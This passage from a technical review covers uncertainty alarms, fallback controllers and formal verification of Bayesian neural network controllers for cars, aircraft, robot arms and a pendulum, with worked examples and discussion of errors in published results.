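Dropout caught about as many failures as the ensembles, but most of its alarms were false. The three-second column is probably more useful, because earlier work in this simulator suggests that three seconds is enough time to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour. In moderately bad weather, even the ensemble of 50 networks missed 30 per cent of failures at three seconds. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because Grewal and colleagues report each method at the threshold that worked best in these tests. Computation was less of an obstacle, since five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image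 and fifty took 17.7.

The share of correct alarms would be much lower in ordinary driving, where failures are rare. Grewal and colleagues set the ensembles' threshold so that about one in 1,000 windows of normal driving should cause a false alarm. With one-second windows, that is 3.6 false alarms per hour. If the car failed once in 1,000 hours, there would be about 3,600 false alarms for each real failure.

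A strict limit on false alarms can make an alarm miss most events. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark based on real driving, tests how well models predict when drivers will take over from an automated system. When allowed one false alarm per hour, the best model predicted 28 per cent of takeovers. These models do not use weight uncertainty, so the figure is only a rough guide to how a Bayesian alarm would perform.

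*Automatic AI controller that can drive with confidence* tested an alarm on a Bayesian controller but did not report missed or false alarm rates. A person took over when the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the sampled steering values divided by their mean, stayed beyond ±3 for 50 steps, or 0.1 seconds. The car completed an unfamiliar 7-kilometre lap without help, but the person took over at some hairpin bends on twistier tracks.

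The coefficient of variation is a poor measure for steering, because the mean is close to zero on a straight road. A mean of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.04 gives a coefficient of 4. In a sharp bend, a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives only 0.4, although the draws vary five times as much.

### Handing control to a fallback

An alarm makes a system safer only if a better controller can take over in time. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) uses an ensemble of networks to estimate the value of each possible action. The car takes the highest-valued action on which the networks agree closely enough, and uses a preset safe action only if there is none. It can therefore reject an uncertain action without giving up control.

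Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, measured the effect of a fallback in a simulated power grid, where a slower optimisation program takes over from a learned controller when uncertainty is high. To set the threshold, Zhang collected states in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference controller, and chose what share of them the alarm could miss. With a 10 per cent miss rate, the fallback took over in 75.8 per cent of test episodes and removed 94.0 per cent of the excess constraint costs in critical states. With a 20 per cent miss rate, these figures fell to 61.5 and 88.0 per cent. The chosen miss rate is reliable only for problems similar to those used to set the threshold.

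The grid controller's uncertainty comes from networks that predict future reward, which includes penalties for breaking the grid's limits, so it may reflect danger better than disagreement about actions does. With the threshold set to detect 95 per cent of unfamiliar episodes, the largest ensemble raised false alarms in 5.8 per cent of familiar ones. Simple measures of distance from the training data did almost as well. But Zhang found that the ensemble's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.61 with the loss of reward, while the simpler measures had slightly negative correlations, so they could be used to detect unfamiliar episodes but not to identify the harmful ones.

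In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to a simulated robot arm handling laboratory glassware. A rule-based controller takes over when the networks in an ensemble disagree strongly for most of a short window. With ten networks and the strictest threshold, the success rate for picking up and placing an object rose from 69.0 to 96.3 per cent. Some of this gain may come simply from the rule-based controller being more reliable, although it is slower. The disagreement alarm's F1 score, which combines missed and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.87 to 0.91 across the three tasks.

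The backup helped less with inserting a vial into a rack. Fifteen networks succeeded 42 per cent of the time alone and 68 per cent with the backup. Even with the backup, the robot dropped or badly tilted the vial in 23 to 35 per cent of runs, depending on the ensemble and threshold. Jones and colleagues saw slightly misplaced vials that never triggered the alarm, and failures that the backup could not undo. In the lifting task, switching to the backup at a bad moment sometimes caused it to tip the object over.

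Waiting for uncertainty to persist reduces false alarms but can delay the response too long. In one simulated encounter in *AutoAgent0* (2026), an uncertainty monitor had to give a warning in three consecutive updates before it could intervene. The warning did not last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian.

A short delay can matter just as much for the pendulum. Suppose the rod leans 0.6 radians and is falling at 1 radian per second. Full torque applied immediately stops it at about 0.73 radians. If the controller instead applies a torque of −0.3 for three more steps, or 0.15 seconds, the rod reaches 0.80 radians, falling at 1.5 radians per second, and even full torque can no longer keep it below the limit of 0.9 radians.

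A gradual response can start earlier because a false alarm does less harm. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reduces a flying robot's speed as disagreement in an ensemble grows. Its filter lets the uncertainty score rise immediately but fall slowly, so the robot doesn't keep speeding up and slowing down. This works for a system that becomes safer as it slows down, but not for a leaning pendulum, which falls sooner if the torque is reduced.

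## Can the probability of safe outputs be given a proven lower bound?

Sampling only estimates the share of safe networks, and the estimate can be too high by chance. In 2020, Wicker and colleagues showed how to calculate a proven lower bound on the true share. Their method checks whole ranges of weights at once and adds up the posterior probability of the ranges it proves safe.

### Safety as posterior mass

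The designer first chooses a region T of inputs and a set S of safe outputs. For the pendulum, T might contain all leans from 0.2 to 0.5 radians with the rod at rest, and S all torques that push the rod back towards upright. The method bounds

P_safe = the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives an output in S for every input in T

Any fixed weight vector either has this property or lacks it. Let H be the set of all weight vectors that have it. P_safe is then the probability that a weight vector drawn from the posterior lies in H. Nobody can compute H exactly for a network of practical size, because checking even a single network is an NP-complete problem, for which no fast general method is known. But if a designer proves that some smaller set of weight vectors lies inside H, the posterior probability of that set is a lower bound on P_safe.

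Wicker and colleagues build the smaller set from boxes, each with a lower and an upper limit for every weight. The weights are independent under a mean-field Gaussian, so the probability mass of a box is the product of each weight's probability of falling between its limits. The total mass of boxes that do not overlap is the sum of their masses.

The proof assumes that the check never passes an unsafe box. If the check rejects some safe boxes, the bound is still valid but lower than necessary. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026) states this assumption explicitly and uses the same kind of check on models that several parties train separately.

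### One neuron by hand

Suppose a single neuron computes ReLU(w · x + b), with the weight w in [0.8, 1.2], the bias b in [−0.1, 0.1] and the input x in [0.5, 1.0]. The product w · x ranges from 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4 to 1.2 · 1.0 = 1.2. Adding the bias gives values between 0.3 and 1.3, which ReLU leaves unchanged because they are all positive. If every output in this range is safe, the whole box of weight and bias values is safe for these inputs.

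Suppose the posterior for w is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the posterior for b is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. Each range extends two standard deviations either side of the mean, so it contains 95.4 per cent of the probability. The box contains 0.954 · 0.954, or 91 per cent, so at least 91 per cent of the neurons drawn from this posterior are safe across the whole input range.

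With only two weights, we can calculate the exact probability, 99.4 per cent. The box misses many safe combinations. For example, a weight of 1.25 with a bias of 0 lies outside it but gives outputs from 0.63 to 1.25. Adding more boxes around the first one would raise the lower bound towards the exact probability.

### From one neuron to a network

Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer, using the limits on one layer's outputs as the limits on the next layer's inputs. When weights or inputs can be negative, the smallest and largest products still occur at the ends of the two ranges, so the program only has to try four combinations of endpoints for each product.

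Interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between units. Suppose two hidden units both output x, which lies between 0.5 and 1.0, and the network subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but subtracting the intervals gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5. This could easily make the program reject a safe box.

Linear bound propagation avoids some of this loss by keeping upper and lower limits that are linear functions of the inputs and weights. For the neuron above, w − 0.8 and x − 0.5 are never negative, so their product isn't either. Multiplying it out gives

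w · x ≥ 0.8x + 0.5w − 0.4

The right-hand side contains no products of variables, so the program can carry it into the next layer. ReLU also needs a linear bound. For inputs between −1 and 1, its output never exceeds the straight line that rises from 0 at −1 to 1 at 1.

The full algorithm is short:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior.
2. Put a box around it, extending a chosen multiple of each weight's spread in both directions.
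3. Propagate the input region and the box through the network together.
4. Keep the box if every possible output is safe, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat for many draws, deal with any overlaps, and add up the mass of the boxes that remain.

A larger box contains more probability mass, but it is also more likely to include an unsafe network or to fail verification because the propagated bounds are too loose.

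### The aircraft test

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot whether to climb, descend or carry on. The network had four inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, 512 hidden units and nine possible advisories. They trained it by variational inference on about five million examples, and it chose the right advisory in 91 per cent of test cases.

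There were four properties: the network must always advise a fast descent in one set of encounters, always advise a fast climb in another, never advise a fast descent in a third, and never advise a fast climb in a fourth.

| Property | Published bound, intervals | Time (seconds) | Published bound, linear | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always descend | 0.9739 | 136 | 0.9798 | 723 |
| Always climb | 0.9701 | 117 | 0.9867 | 628 |
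| Never descend | 0.9999 | 26 | 0.9999 | 139 |
| Never climb | 0.9999 | 26 | 0.9999 | 148 |

The linear method took about five times as long and slightly improved the bounds for the first two properties. The program drew 9,000 to 10,500 sets of weights for those two properties and 2,000 for each of the others.

The method is correct, but these figures are not reliable. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) report in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the published program added up the boxes incorrectly and greatly overstated the bounds. Two machine-learning researchers who had not been told about the problem reviewed that part of the code, and each found the same mistake.

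A case with two weights shows what went wrong. Suppose both weights have a standard normal posterior, and the program has verified two boxes. In one box both weights lie between −2 and 0, and in the other both lie between 0 and 2. Each box holds about 23 per cent of the mass, so the correct bound is 46 per cent. The program would instead combine the ranges for each weight separately, giving a range of −2 to 2 that holds 95.4 per cent of that weight's mass, and then multiply the two probabilities to get 91 per cent. That figure includes networks with one positive and one negative weight, which the program never verified.

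The error grows quickly with the size of the network. With ten weights, the same two boxes hold 0.1 per cent of the mass, but the faulty calculation gives 63 per cent. The aircraft network has more than 7,000 weights. A single box holding 97 per cent of its posterior would have to extend about 4.6 standard deviations from the mean in every weight, and every network inside would have to be safe. Batten and colleagues corrected the program for their own image tests but did not repeat the aircraft test, so the true bounds for that test remain unknown.

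### Growing the boxes

Correct bounds are hard to obtain for large networks because a box's probability is the product of one factor per weight. A range of three standard deviations either side of the mean holds 99.7 per cent of one weight's probability, but Batten and colleagues point out that the corresponding box for 1,000 weights holds less than 8 per cent. Adding boxes of the same size helps little, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights.

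Putting the boxes around random draws makes this worse, because a draw usually has some weights well away from their means, where a box covers less probability. For the pendulum controller's 65 weights, a box of this size around a typical draw holds only about a tenth as much probability as one around the mean.

Batten and colleagues therefore let each box grow. Their first algorithm starts with a small box and repeatedly enlarges it, checking it each time, until a check fails. The second also uses the network's gradient to extend the box further in directions that leave the output unchanged or move it away from the safety limit. For example, if a hidden unit's input is negative, ReLU outputs zero and the unit's output weight has no effect, so the box can often extend a long way along that weight.

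They compared the methods on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), allowing each method the same number of checks. The table gives the average proven lower bound on the probability that a drawn network classifies an image correctly under every permitted change to that image.

| Network | Fixed boxes (%) | Growing boxes (%) | Growing boxes with gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
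| Digits, one layer of 128 units | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| Digits, one layer of 512 units | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| Digits, two layers of 50 units | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| Digits, two layers of 512 units | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| Digits, two layers of 1,024 units | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Photographs, three random layers | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

The improvement was largest for networks with one hidden layer, where the bounds at least doubled. For one photograph, using the gradient raised the bound from 36.5 to 97.8 per cent. Calculating the gradients added at most 3.3 per cent to the running time. But neither algorithm proved anything for the largest digit network, and most of the bounds were still well below estimates from sampling.

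Even these results involve very little uncertainty about the weights. In the digit networks taken from the 2020 work, the posterior standard deviations were about 0.00001, so networks sampled from the posterior were nearly identical. For the one-layer network with 256 units, 89 per cent of the correctly classified images had a bound either above 99.9 per cent or below 0.1 per cent. In the photograph test, the images did not vary, so the proof only had to cover the spread of the weights.

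Another approach divides the space systematically instead of drawing boxes at random. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) does this for an ordinary network with random inputs. It splits the input space into boxes, guided by the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and splits again any box it cannot classify as safe or unsafe. The boxes never overlap, so their probabilities can be added without double counting. But a weight space usually has far more dimensions than an input space, so the method may not work for thousands of random weights.

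### Upper bounds and averaged actions

A low bound may mean that the controller is dangerous or only that the proof is weak. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, help separate these cases by adding an upper bound. They look for boxes in which every network breaks the property, and subtract the mass of those boxes from 1. When boxes overlap, they use the Bonferroni inequality, which subtracts the mass of each pairwise overlap from the boxes' total mass so that the unsafe mass is never overestimated. If the lower bound is 0.10 and the upper bound is 0.15, the controller is unsafe for most draws. If the upper bound is instead 0.95, the designer has learned little.

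They also bound the average output, which matters for a controller that averages its draws. Suppose boxes holding 90 per cent of the mass give torques between −0.6 and −0.4, and the program limits every drawn torque to between −1 and 1 before averaging. The remaining 10 per cent of networks could give any torque within those limits. The average torque then lies between 0.9 · (−0.6) + 0.1 · (−1) = −0.64 and 0.9 · (−0.4) + 0.1 · 1 = −0.26. Both bounds are negative, so the controller pushes in the right direction even though some of its networks might push the wrong way.

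Their largest test covered another aircraft system, in which 40 Bayesian networks recommend turns. They divided its inputs into 1.8 million regions and reported that 74 per cent were safe, with P_safe above 0.98, and about 21 per cent unsafe, with P_safe below 0.05. The calculation took 61 hours. A map like this shows which encounters need more training data.

The published settings cannot produce these bounds. Wicker and colleagues describe networks of about 5,000 weights and five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations on either side of a sampled weight vector. A range of that width holds at most 98.8 per cent of one weight's probability. When this is multiplied over 5,000 weights, the five boxes together hold far less than a billionth of the posterior probability. Either the program used other settings or it calculated the probability differently, and someone should recalculate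 the percentages before a designer relies on them.

### What a bound of 97 per cent would mean

If P_safe is proven to be at least 0.97, a network drawn from the fitted posterior has at least a 97 per cent chance of giving safe outputs for every input in the region. This bound does not measure how often accidents will happen. A network counts as unsafe if it fails at a single input, even one the system might never encounter. Accidents can also happen with a network that counts as safe, because a torque that opposes the pendulum's lean may be too weak to hold the rod up.

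The bound covers a whole run only if the controller uses the same sampled network throughout and the states stay within the region. If the controller samples a new network at every step, the guaranteed probability that 100 actions are all safe falls to about 5 per cent.

P_safe can also be high merely because a narrow prior or a wrongly weighted KL term has shrunk the posterior around mean weights that give safe outputs.

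### From single outputs to whole runs

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, extended the method to a closed loop to find a lower bound on the probability that a vehicle reaches a goal within a set number of steps and avoids every unsafe state on the way. Their Bayesian network models the vehicle, with some added noise, and the controller is a separate policy with no random weights.

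The calculation divides the state space into small regions and works backwards from the goal. Suppose region A is next to the goal and region B is next to A. The program finds boxes of weights for which the model moves every state in A into the goal under the policy's action. If these boxes hold 95 per cent of the posterior probability, A gets a bound of 0.95. If the boxes for which the model moves every state in B into A hold 90 per cent, B gets a bound of 0.90 · 0.95 = 0.855. Unsafe regions get a bound of zero. The program continues until it reaches the first step.

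Noise lowers the bounds further. The program only accounts for noise up to a limit, and the noise in each state variable stays within that limit 99 per cent of the time. With four state variables, every step multiplies the bound by 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, so a state ten steps from the goal cannot get a bound above 0.67, however good the policy is. The calculation also covers only a limited number of steps, and safety for unlimited time needs a different kind of proof.

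In principle, the same recursion could handle a Bayesian controller with known dynamics. Suppose a pendulum's lean is between 0.1 and 0.2 radians and its velocity is between −0.1 and 0.1, and that all weights in a verified box give torques between −0.4 and −0.2 for those states. The equations of motion then put the next velocity between −0.24 and 0.10 and the next lean between 0.09 and 0.21. If the controller draws new weights at every step, the probability mass of the box is a lower bound on the probability of moving into that range.

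### How close the bounds come

For starting states near the goal, Wicker and colleagues compared the bounds with the share of successful runs in 100 simulations. They then retrained the policies to raise the bound and repeated the comparison.

| Vehicle and task | Simulated success | Proven bound | Simulated success, retrained | Proven bound, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, open space | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
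| Car, zigzag course | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft, open space | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

Retraining made the puck more successful and easier to certify, because the original policy had not pushed it hard enough in one direction. In an obstacle course, states directly behind the obstacle got a bound of zero even though simulated runs from there reached the goal. The bounds also depend on adding up boxes correctly, so they should get the same check that exposed the error in the 2020 program.

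*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) extends the method by searching for the action with the highest bound in each region. On the hardest task, this more than quadrupled the number of certified states and more than tripled the average bound, compared with policies learned only from data. Most of these tests used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which represents the posterior as a finite list of networks. The boxes can then shrink to single points, and each network on the list contributes its share of the posterior probability. This avoids the problem of vanishing mass, but the proof covers only the networks on the list.

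The number of regions limits the method to systems with few state variables. With 100 divisions per variable, the pendulum needs 10,000 regions, but a vehicle with four state variables needs 100 million. The program must check these regions again for each time step. For a simulated robot car with more than 20 state variables, Wicker and colleagues certified only that the next action would not move the car away from the goal.

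### A proof about the model

Both closed-loop papers assume that the model draws new weights at every step. A real vehicle's dynamics do not change from step to step, so the calculated probability of safety can be too high. Suppose a steady side wind shifts a vehicle by the same unknown distance at every step. The posterior for that distance has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the vehicle must be within 1 metre of its line after 25 steps. If the model draws a new distance at each step, the shifts partly cancel and the vehicle succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If the model draws one distance and keeps it, as a steady wind requires, the vehicle succeeds only 31 per cent of the time. A lower bound of 90 per cent, correctly proven under the first assumption, would therefore greatly overstate the real vehicle's chance of success.

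The simulated success rates in the table don't test for this, because those runs used the Bayesian model too. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that if the posterior is wrong, the calculated probability may not match the true one. For example, a model fitted to thousands of recordings of a light pendulum could give a bound close to 1 for a controller that would drop a heavier pendulum every time.

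## Can limiting the weights keep the controller safe for all time?

A proven lower bound on the probability of safety still allows some failures, and in a closed loop it covers only a limited number of steps. Lechner and colleagues aim for sure safety instead. They restrict the controller's weights to a box around the posterior means, then use a solver to prove that no sequence of weights drawn from the box can cause a failure.

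### Why the controller cannot keep all its weights

Normally distributed weights have unbounded support, meaning they can take any value, and the network's actions usually do too. In the pendulum's controller, the output constant b₂ adds directly to the torque. If b₂ is large enough, the controller applies full torque in one direction whatever the rod is doing. Five such draws in a row would push an upright, motionless rod past the speed limit. Lechner and colleagues therefore describe BNNs as "usually unsafe by default". Even a tiny risk matters when controllers run in millions of vehicles.

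### A controller with one weight

The idea is easiest to see in a system with one state variable and one weight:

x(t+1) = (1.1 − w) · x(t), with w drawn from N(0.6, 0.1²)

Here 0.1 is the standard deviation. Runs start between −0.6 and 0.6, and every state outside that interval is unsafe. The state would grow by 10 per cent at each step if the weight were zero, but it halves at each step with the mean weight of 0.6.

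Within five standard deviations of the mean, w lies between 0.1 and 1.1, so the multiplier 1.1 − w lies between 0 and 1 and the state never moves further from zero. The state therefore stays in the interval forever, whatever sequence of weights the controller draws from this range.

A weight below 0.1 gives a multiplier above 1. If the controller draws one weight and keeps it for the whole run, about one run in 3.5 million gets such a weight and fails, because its state grows without limit. Drawing a new weight at every step makes failure much rarer, because typical draws quickly shrink the state. Once the state has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3, a single draw can take it out of the interval only if the weight is at least 15 standard deviations below the mean. But a run that starts at the edge can still fail on its first step.

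Limiting the draws to within five standard deviations of the mean removes this risk. For a single weight, the limit excludes fewer than one draw in a million, but the excluded share can be far larger when there are many weights.

The upper limit is stricter than necessary. A weight of 2.1 gives a multiplier of −1, which reverses the sign of the state but keeps it in the interval, so every weight from 0.1 to 2.1 is safe. A box centred on the mean extends equally in both directions, so it can reach only as far as the safe limit nearer the mean. Lechner and colleagues acknowledge that such boxes are restrictive and suggest studying more general shapes.

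### Why the proof covers new weights at every step

In the one-weight system, the interval from −0.6 to 0.6 is a positive invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves. To prove safety for a box of weights, Lechner and colleagues look for a set of states that meets three conditions:

- It contains every starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in the set, every network in the box leads to a next state that is also in the set.

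The proof is by induction. The run starts in the set, and if it is in the set at one step, it is still in the set at the next, whatever weights the controller draws from the box. The weights can change between steps, so the proof covers any sequence of draws, even if an opponent picks the worst weights in the box each time.

Checking each network separately would not be enough. Suppose one controller turns the state (a, b) into (2b, 0), and another turns it into (0, 2a). Either one alone brings every state to (0, 0) in two steps. But if the system alternates between them, the state goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and keeps doubling. So no bounded set containing (0, 1) is positively invariant under both controllers.

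This protection makes the proof harder than necessary for some controllers. A controller that draws its weights once per run might be safe for a wider box, but the method requires a single invariant that works for every network in the box. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (2021) introduced proofs of safety over unlimited time for ordinary neural controllers, which have only one set of weights to check.

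A Lyapunov function, the traditional tool for proving stability, must decrease at every step until the system reaches a fixed target region. A positive invariant doesn't require the system to settle anywhere, so it also suits tasks such as avoiding another vehicle.

### Why the invariant has to be learned

The starting region was itself an invariant in the one-weight system, but this is not usually so. One of the test tasks of Lechner and colleagues has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and an action u limited to between −1 and 1:

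x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + 0.2 · u(t)

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + 0.3 · x₂(t+1) + 0.05 · u(t)

Both variables start between −0.6 and 0.6, and a state is unsafe once either variable reaches 1.2 in absolute value. From (0.6, 0.6), even the strongest correction, u = −1, leads to (0.67, 0.4), which is outside the starting region. If the controller keeps applying u = −1, x₁ peaks at 0.68 and then falls.

The set of all states that are not yet unsafe is not an invariant either, because from (1.1, 1.1) even the strongest correction takes x₁ to 1.32, which is unsafe. An invariant has to include (0.67, 0.4) and exclude (1.1, 1.1). Its exact shape depends on the controller, so Lechner and colleagues train a second neural network to find it.

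### Describing a whole box of networks with linear constraints

The solver has to check the third condition for infinitely many networks, because each weight in the box can take any value within r of its mean. The half-width r is the same for every weight. If the solver treated both the weights and the hidden values as unknowns, it would have to handle their products, which are nonlinear.

Lechner and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative. The smallest product of a weight and a hidden value therefore always occurs at the weight's lower limit, and the largest at its upper limit. Let hᵢ be the output of hidden unit i, Mᵢ the mean of its output weight and m the mean of the output constant. The possible torques u then satisfy

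Σ (Mᵢ − r) · hᵢ + (m − r) ≤ u ≤ Σ (Mᵢ + r) · hᵢ + (m + r)

The means and r are fixed numbers, so both limits are linear in the hidden values. The individual weights no longer appear in the problem.

This step loses no precision. As the weights move continuously from their lower to their upper limits, the torque passes through every value in between, so some network in the box produces each torque that the constraints allow. The same argument works for each hidden unit, because no two units share incoming weights. Lechner and colleagues use this argument to prove that the constraints for an unsafe output have no solution exactly when every network in the box is safe. Interval propagation can reject a box even when every network in it is safe.

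The solver also has to represent ReLU. Suppose a hidden unit's input a is known to lie between a negative number L and a positive number U. A variable z, which can only be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is active:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ U · z, h ≤ a − L · (1 − z)

These constraints force h to equal a when z is 1 and to equal zero when z is 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with many solvers. This formulation requires finite limits on the inputs and weights, and piecewise linear dynamics. Lechner and colleagues mention other solvers that can handle unbounded or curved sets, but these are generally slower on large problems.

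### Inputs that can be negative

The first layer needs extra care if its weights are random, because the pendulum's lean and velocity can be negative. When a negative input multiplies a weight, the smallest product occurs at the weight's upper limit. The solver does not know the sign in advance, so Lechner and colleagues split each input into a positive part x⁺ = ReLU(x) and a negative part x⁻ = −ReLU(−x). At least one of them is always zero. For a hidden unit with one input, the limits become

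(M − r) · x⁺ + (M + r) · x⁻ + (m − r) ≤ a ≤ (M + r) · x⁺ + (M − r) · x⁻ + (m + r)

(The published constraints have the wrong symbol in place of x⁺ in the upper limit, but the proof in the appendix uses the correct formula.)

Leaving out the split could produce a false proof. Take a hidden unit with a mean weight of 0.35 on the lean, a mean constant of 0 and a half-width of 0.1. At a lean of −0.5, its input can lie anywhere from −0.325 to −0.025. The formula for non-negative inputs would give a range of −0.225 to −0.125, which is only a third as wide as the true range. The solver could then miss a dangerous network and accept the box as safe.

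### The learner and the verifier

The network that represents the invariant, g, is an ordinary one with fixed weights and a single output. A state x belongs to the candidate set if g(x) is at least zero. The search alternates between training this network and checking it:

1. Label a sample of starting states "inside" and a sample of unsafe states "outside", and train g to classify them.
2. Search for a state x inside the set and a network in the box that together lead to a next state x′ outside it. If there are several, choose the pair with the largest difference between g(x) and g(x′).
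3. If there is no such pair, search for a starting state outside the set, and then for an unsafe state inside it.
4. If any search finds a counterexample, add it to the training data, train g again and return to step 2.
5. If all three searches find nothing, the set is a safe positive invariant and the proof is complete.

Training could fix a counterexample from step 2 either by removing x from the set or by adding x′ to it. The loss for the pair is therefore the product of two penalties, one for having x inside the set and one for having x′ outside, and it drops to zero as soon as either classification changes.

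In the task with two state variables, suppose the set contains (0.6, 0.6) but not the next state, (0.67, 0.4). Since (0.6, 0.6) is a starting state, it must stay in the set, so the network has to add (0.67, 0.4). If the set instead contains (1.1, 1.1) but not the next state, (1.32, 0.9), the network has to remove (1.1, 1.1) because (1.32, 0.9) is unsafe.

Lechner and colleagues also tried giving the learner more data at the start, which they call bootstrapping. They picked random states, simulated a run from each one and labelled the state by whether the run became unsafe. These labels can be misleading, because a state may be safe under the weights drawn in that run but unsafe under others in the box. Misleading labels can slow the search but cannot lead to a false proof, because the verifier checks the final set without using them.

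Lechner and colleagues prove that, if the loss counts classification errors, every safe positive invariant has a loss of zero. The proof assumes that every labelled state is either a starting state or an unsafe one. Bootstrapping breaks this assumption, so a valid invariant can have a positive loss, because it may leave out a state from which one simulated run happened to be safe. Even without bootstrapping, the theorem does not guarantee that training will find an invariant.

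### Widening the box

The method starts with a small half-width and increases it until the search fails or runs out of time. Each new search starts with the invariant network and labelled states from the last success. Zeng and colleagues criticise the method because results for smaller boxes cannot be reused. The proofs cannot be reused, since an invariant for a small box may fail when the weights can vary more, but the trained network still gives the next search a better starting point. An invariant for a large box works for every smaller box inside it.

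### Results on three tasks

Lechner and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: the system with two state variables, the inverted pendulum, and an agent avoiding an approaching intruder. For each task they used two controllers with 16 hidden units, one with random weights only in the output layer and one with random weights in every layer. The invariant network had 12 hidden units in the first two tasks and 32 in the third.

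The table shows the largest half-width that each version of the method proved safe, in standard deviations of the weights, with the running time in brackets.

| Task and random weights | First candidate only | With retraining | With retraining and bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system, output layer | None (3 s) | 1.5 (569 s) | 2 (760 s) |
| Two-variable system, all layers | 0.2 (3 s) | 0.5 (6 s) | 0.5 (96 s) |
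| Pendulum, output layer | None (2 s) | 2 (220 s) | 2 (40 s) |
| Pendulum, all layers | None (2 s) | 0.2 (1,729 s) | 1.5 (877 s) |
| Collision avoidance, output layer | None (2 s) | None | 2 (154 s) |
| Collision avoidance, all layers | None (2 s) | None | 1.5 (225 s) |

Retraining on counterexamples matters most. Without it, the first candidate failed for five of the six controllers, including all those for the pendulum and collision avoidance. Collision avoidance succeeded only with bootstrapping, which also widened the box for the fully random pendulum controller from 0.2 to 1.5 standard deviations in about half the time. For the fully random controller in the two-variable system, bootstrapping left the proven width unchanged and lengthened the search from 6 seconds to 96. The widths are approximate because Lechner and colleagues tried only a few values for each controller.

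The gap between the two kinds of controller is wider than it looks in the table, which gives half-widths in standard deviations. The fully random controllers have a standard deviation of 0.05, while the others have 0.1. For the pendulum, the verified half-width is therefore 0.075 (1.5 standard deviations) for the fully random controller and 0.2 (2 standard deviations) for the other.

Random weights in both layers are harder to verify because their effects multiply. At a lean of 0.5 radians and no velocity, the earlier controller u = −θ with sixteen equal hidden units gives a torque from −0.02 to −0.98, as before, if only its output layer can vary, by up to 0.2. If every weight can vary by up to 0.075, the torque ranges from −0.07 to full torque. The second box is less than half as wide but lets the torque vary about as much.

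This controller would fail in either box, because its weakest torques would let the rod fall. The trained controllers must push back harder.

### What the collision task proves

In the collision task, an agent and an intruder start at whole-number vertical positions between −2 and 2, with the intruder at a distance of 5. At each step, the intruder comes one unit closer, and the agent can move up one unit, move down one unit or stay where it is. The agent has to be more than one unit above or below the intruder when they meet.

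The appendix defines the unsafe states as those in which the vertical positions differ by at most one and the distance is 5. This must be a mistake, because 5 is also the starting distance. Of the 25 possible starting states, 13 would already be unsafe, so no set could contain every starting state and exclude every unsafe one. After the first step, the distance would be 4 and no collision could happen. The experiments presumably used a different distance, most likely zero. Anyone relying on the result can confirm this in car_env.py, which defines the task in the published code.

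If the collision distance is zero, the task is also much easier than "infinite time" suggests. The danger ends after five steps, when the intruder has passed for good. The agent and intruder can be in only 225 states before they meet. A designer could check which moves the networks in the box allow in each of these states, and then follow every possible path without learning an invariant. The pendulum is a better test of safety over unlimited time, because it can fall at any moment.

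### A failed search does not prove danger

If the search runs out of time, the published algorithm returns "Unsafe", which means only that it found no proof of safety. A counterexample shows that the closed loop can leave one candidate set, but real runs may never reach the state where it leaves.

If every run is safe, a safe positive invariant exists, because the set of all reachable states meets the three conditions. But a network with 12 hidden units may not be able to represent a suitable set, and training may not find one even if the network can.

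Later results suggest that this happened. Zeng and colleagues applied a different method to the same six controllers and verified boxes at least as wide in every case. For the fully random controller of the two-variable system, the half-width rose from 0.5 to 2.3 standard deviations. The two guarantees differ somewhat, though, because Zeng and colleagues treat time as continuous and let the weights change only gradually, whereas Lechner and colleagues allow a sudden change at every step.

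Proving that a box is dangerous requires an actual run that becomes unsafe. A designer could look for one by simulating the system and choosing, at each step, the most harmful weights at the limits of the box. Lechner and colleagues leave a systematic method for refuting safety to future work.

### Noise uses up the safety margin

The proof assumes that the equations of motion are exact and that the controller receives the true state. Even a small disturbance can invalidate its conclusion. In the one-weight system, a weight of 0.1 gives a multiplier of exactly 1, so a state at 0.6 stays there, and any outward push takes it out of the interval.

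Narrowing the box lets the system tolerate larger disturbances but excludes more of the posterior. If the weights stay within four standard deviations of the mean, the multiplier is at most 0.9, and a state at 0.6 moves to 0.54 or less. The system can therefore tolerate a push of up to 0.06 at every step. With three standard deviations, it can tolerate 0.12.

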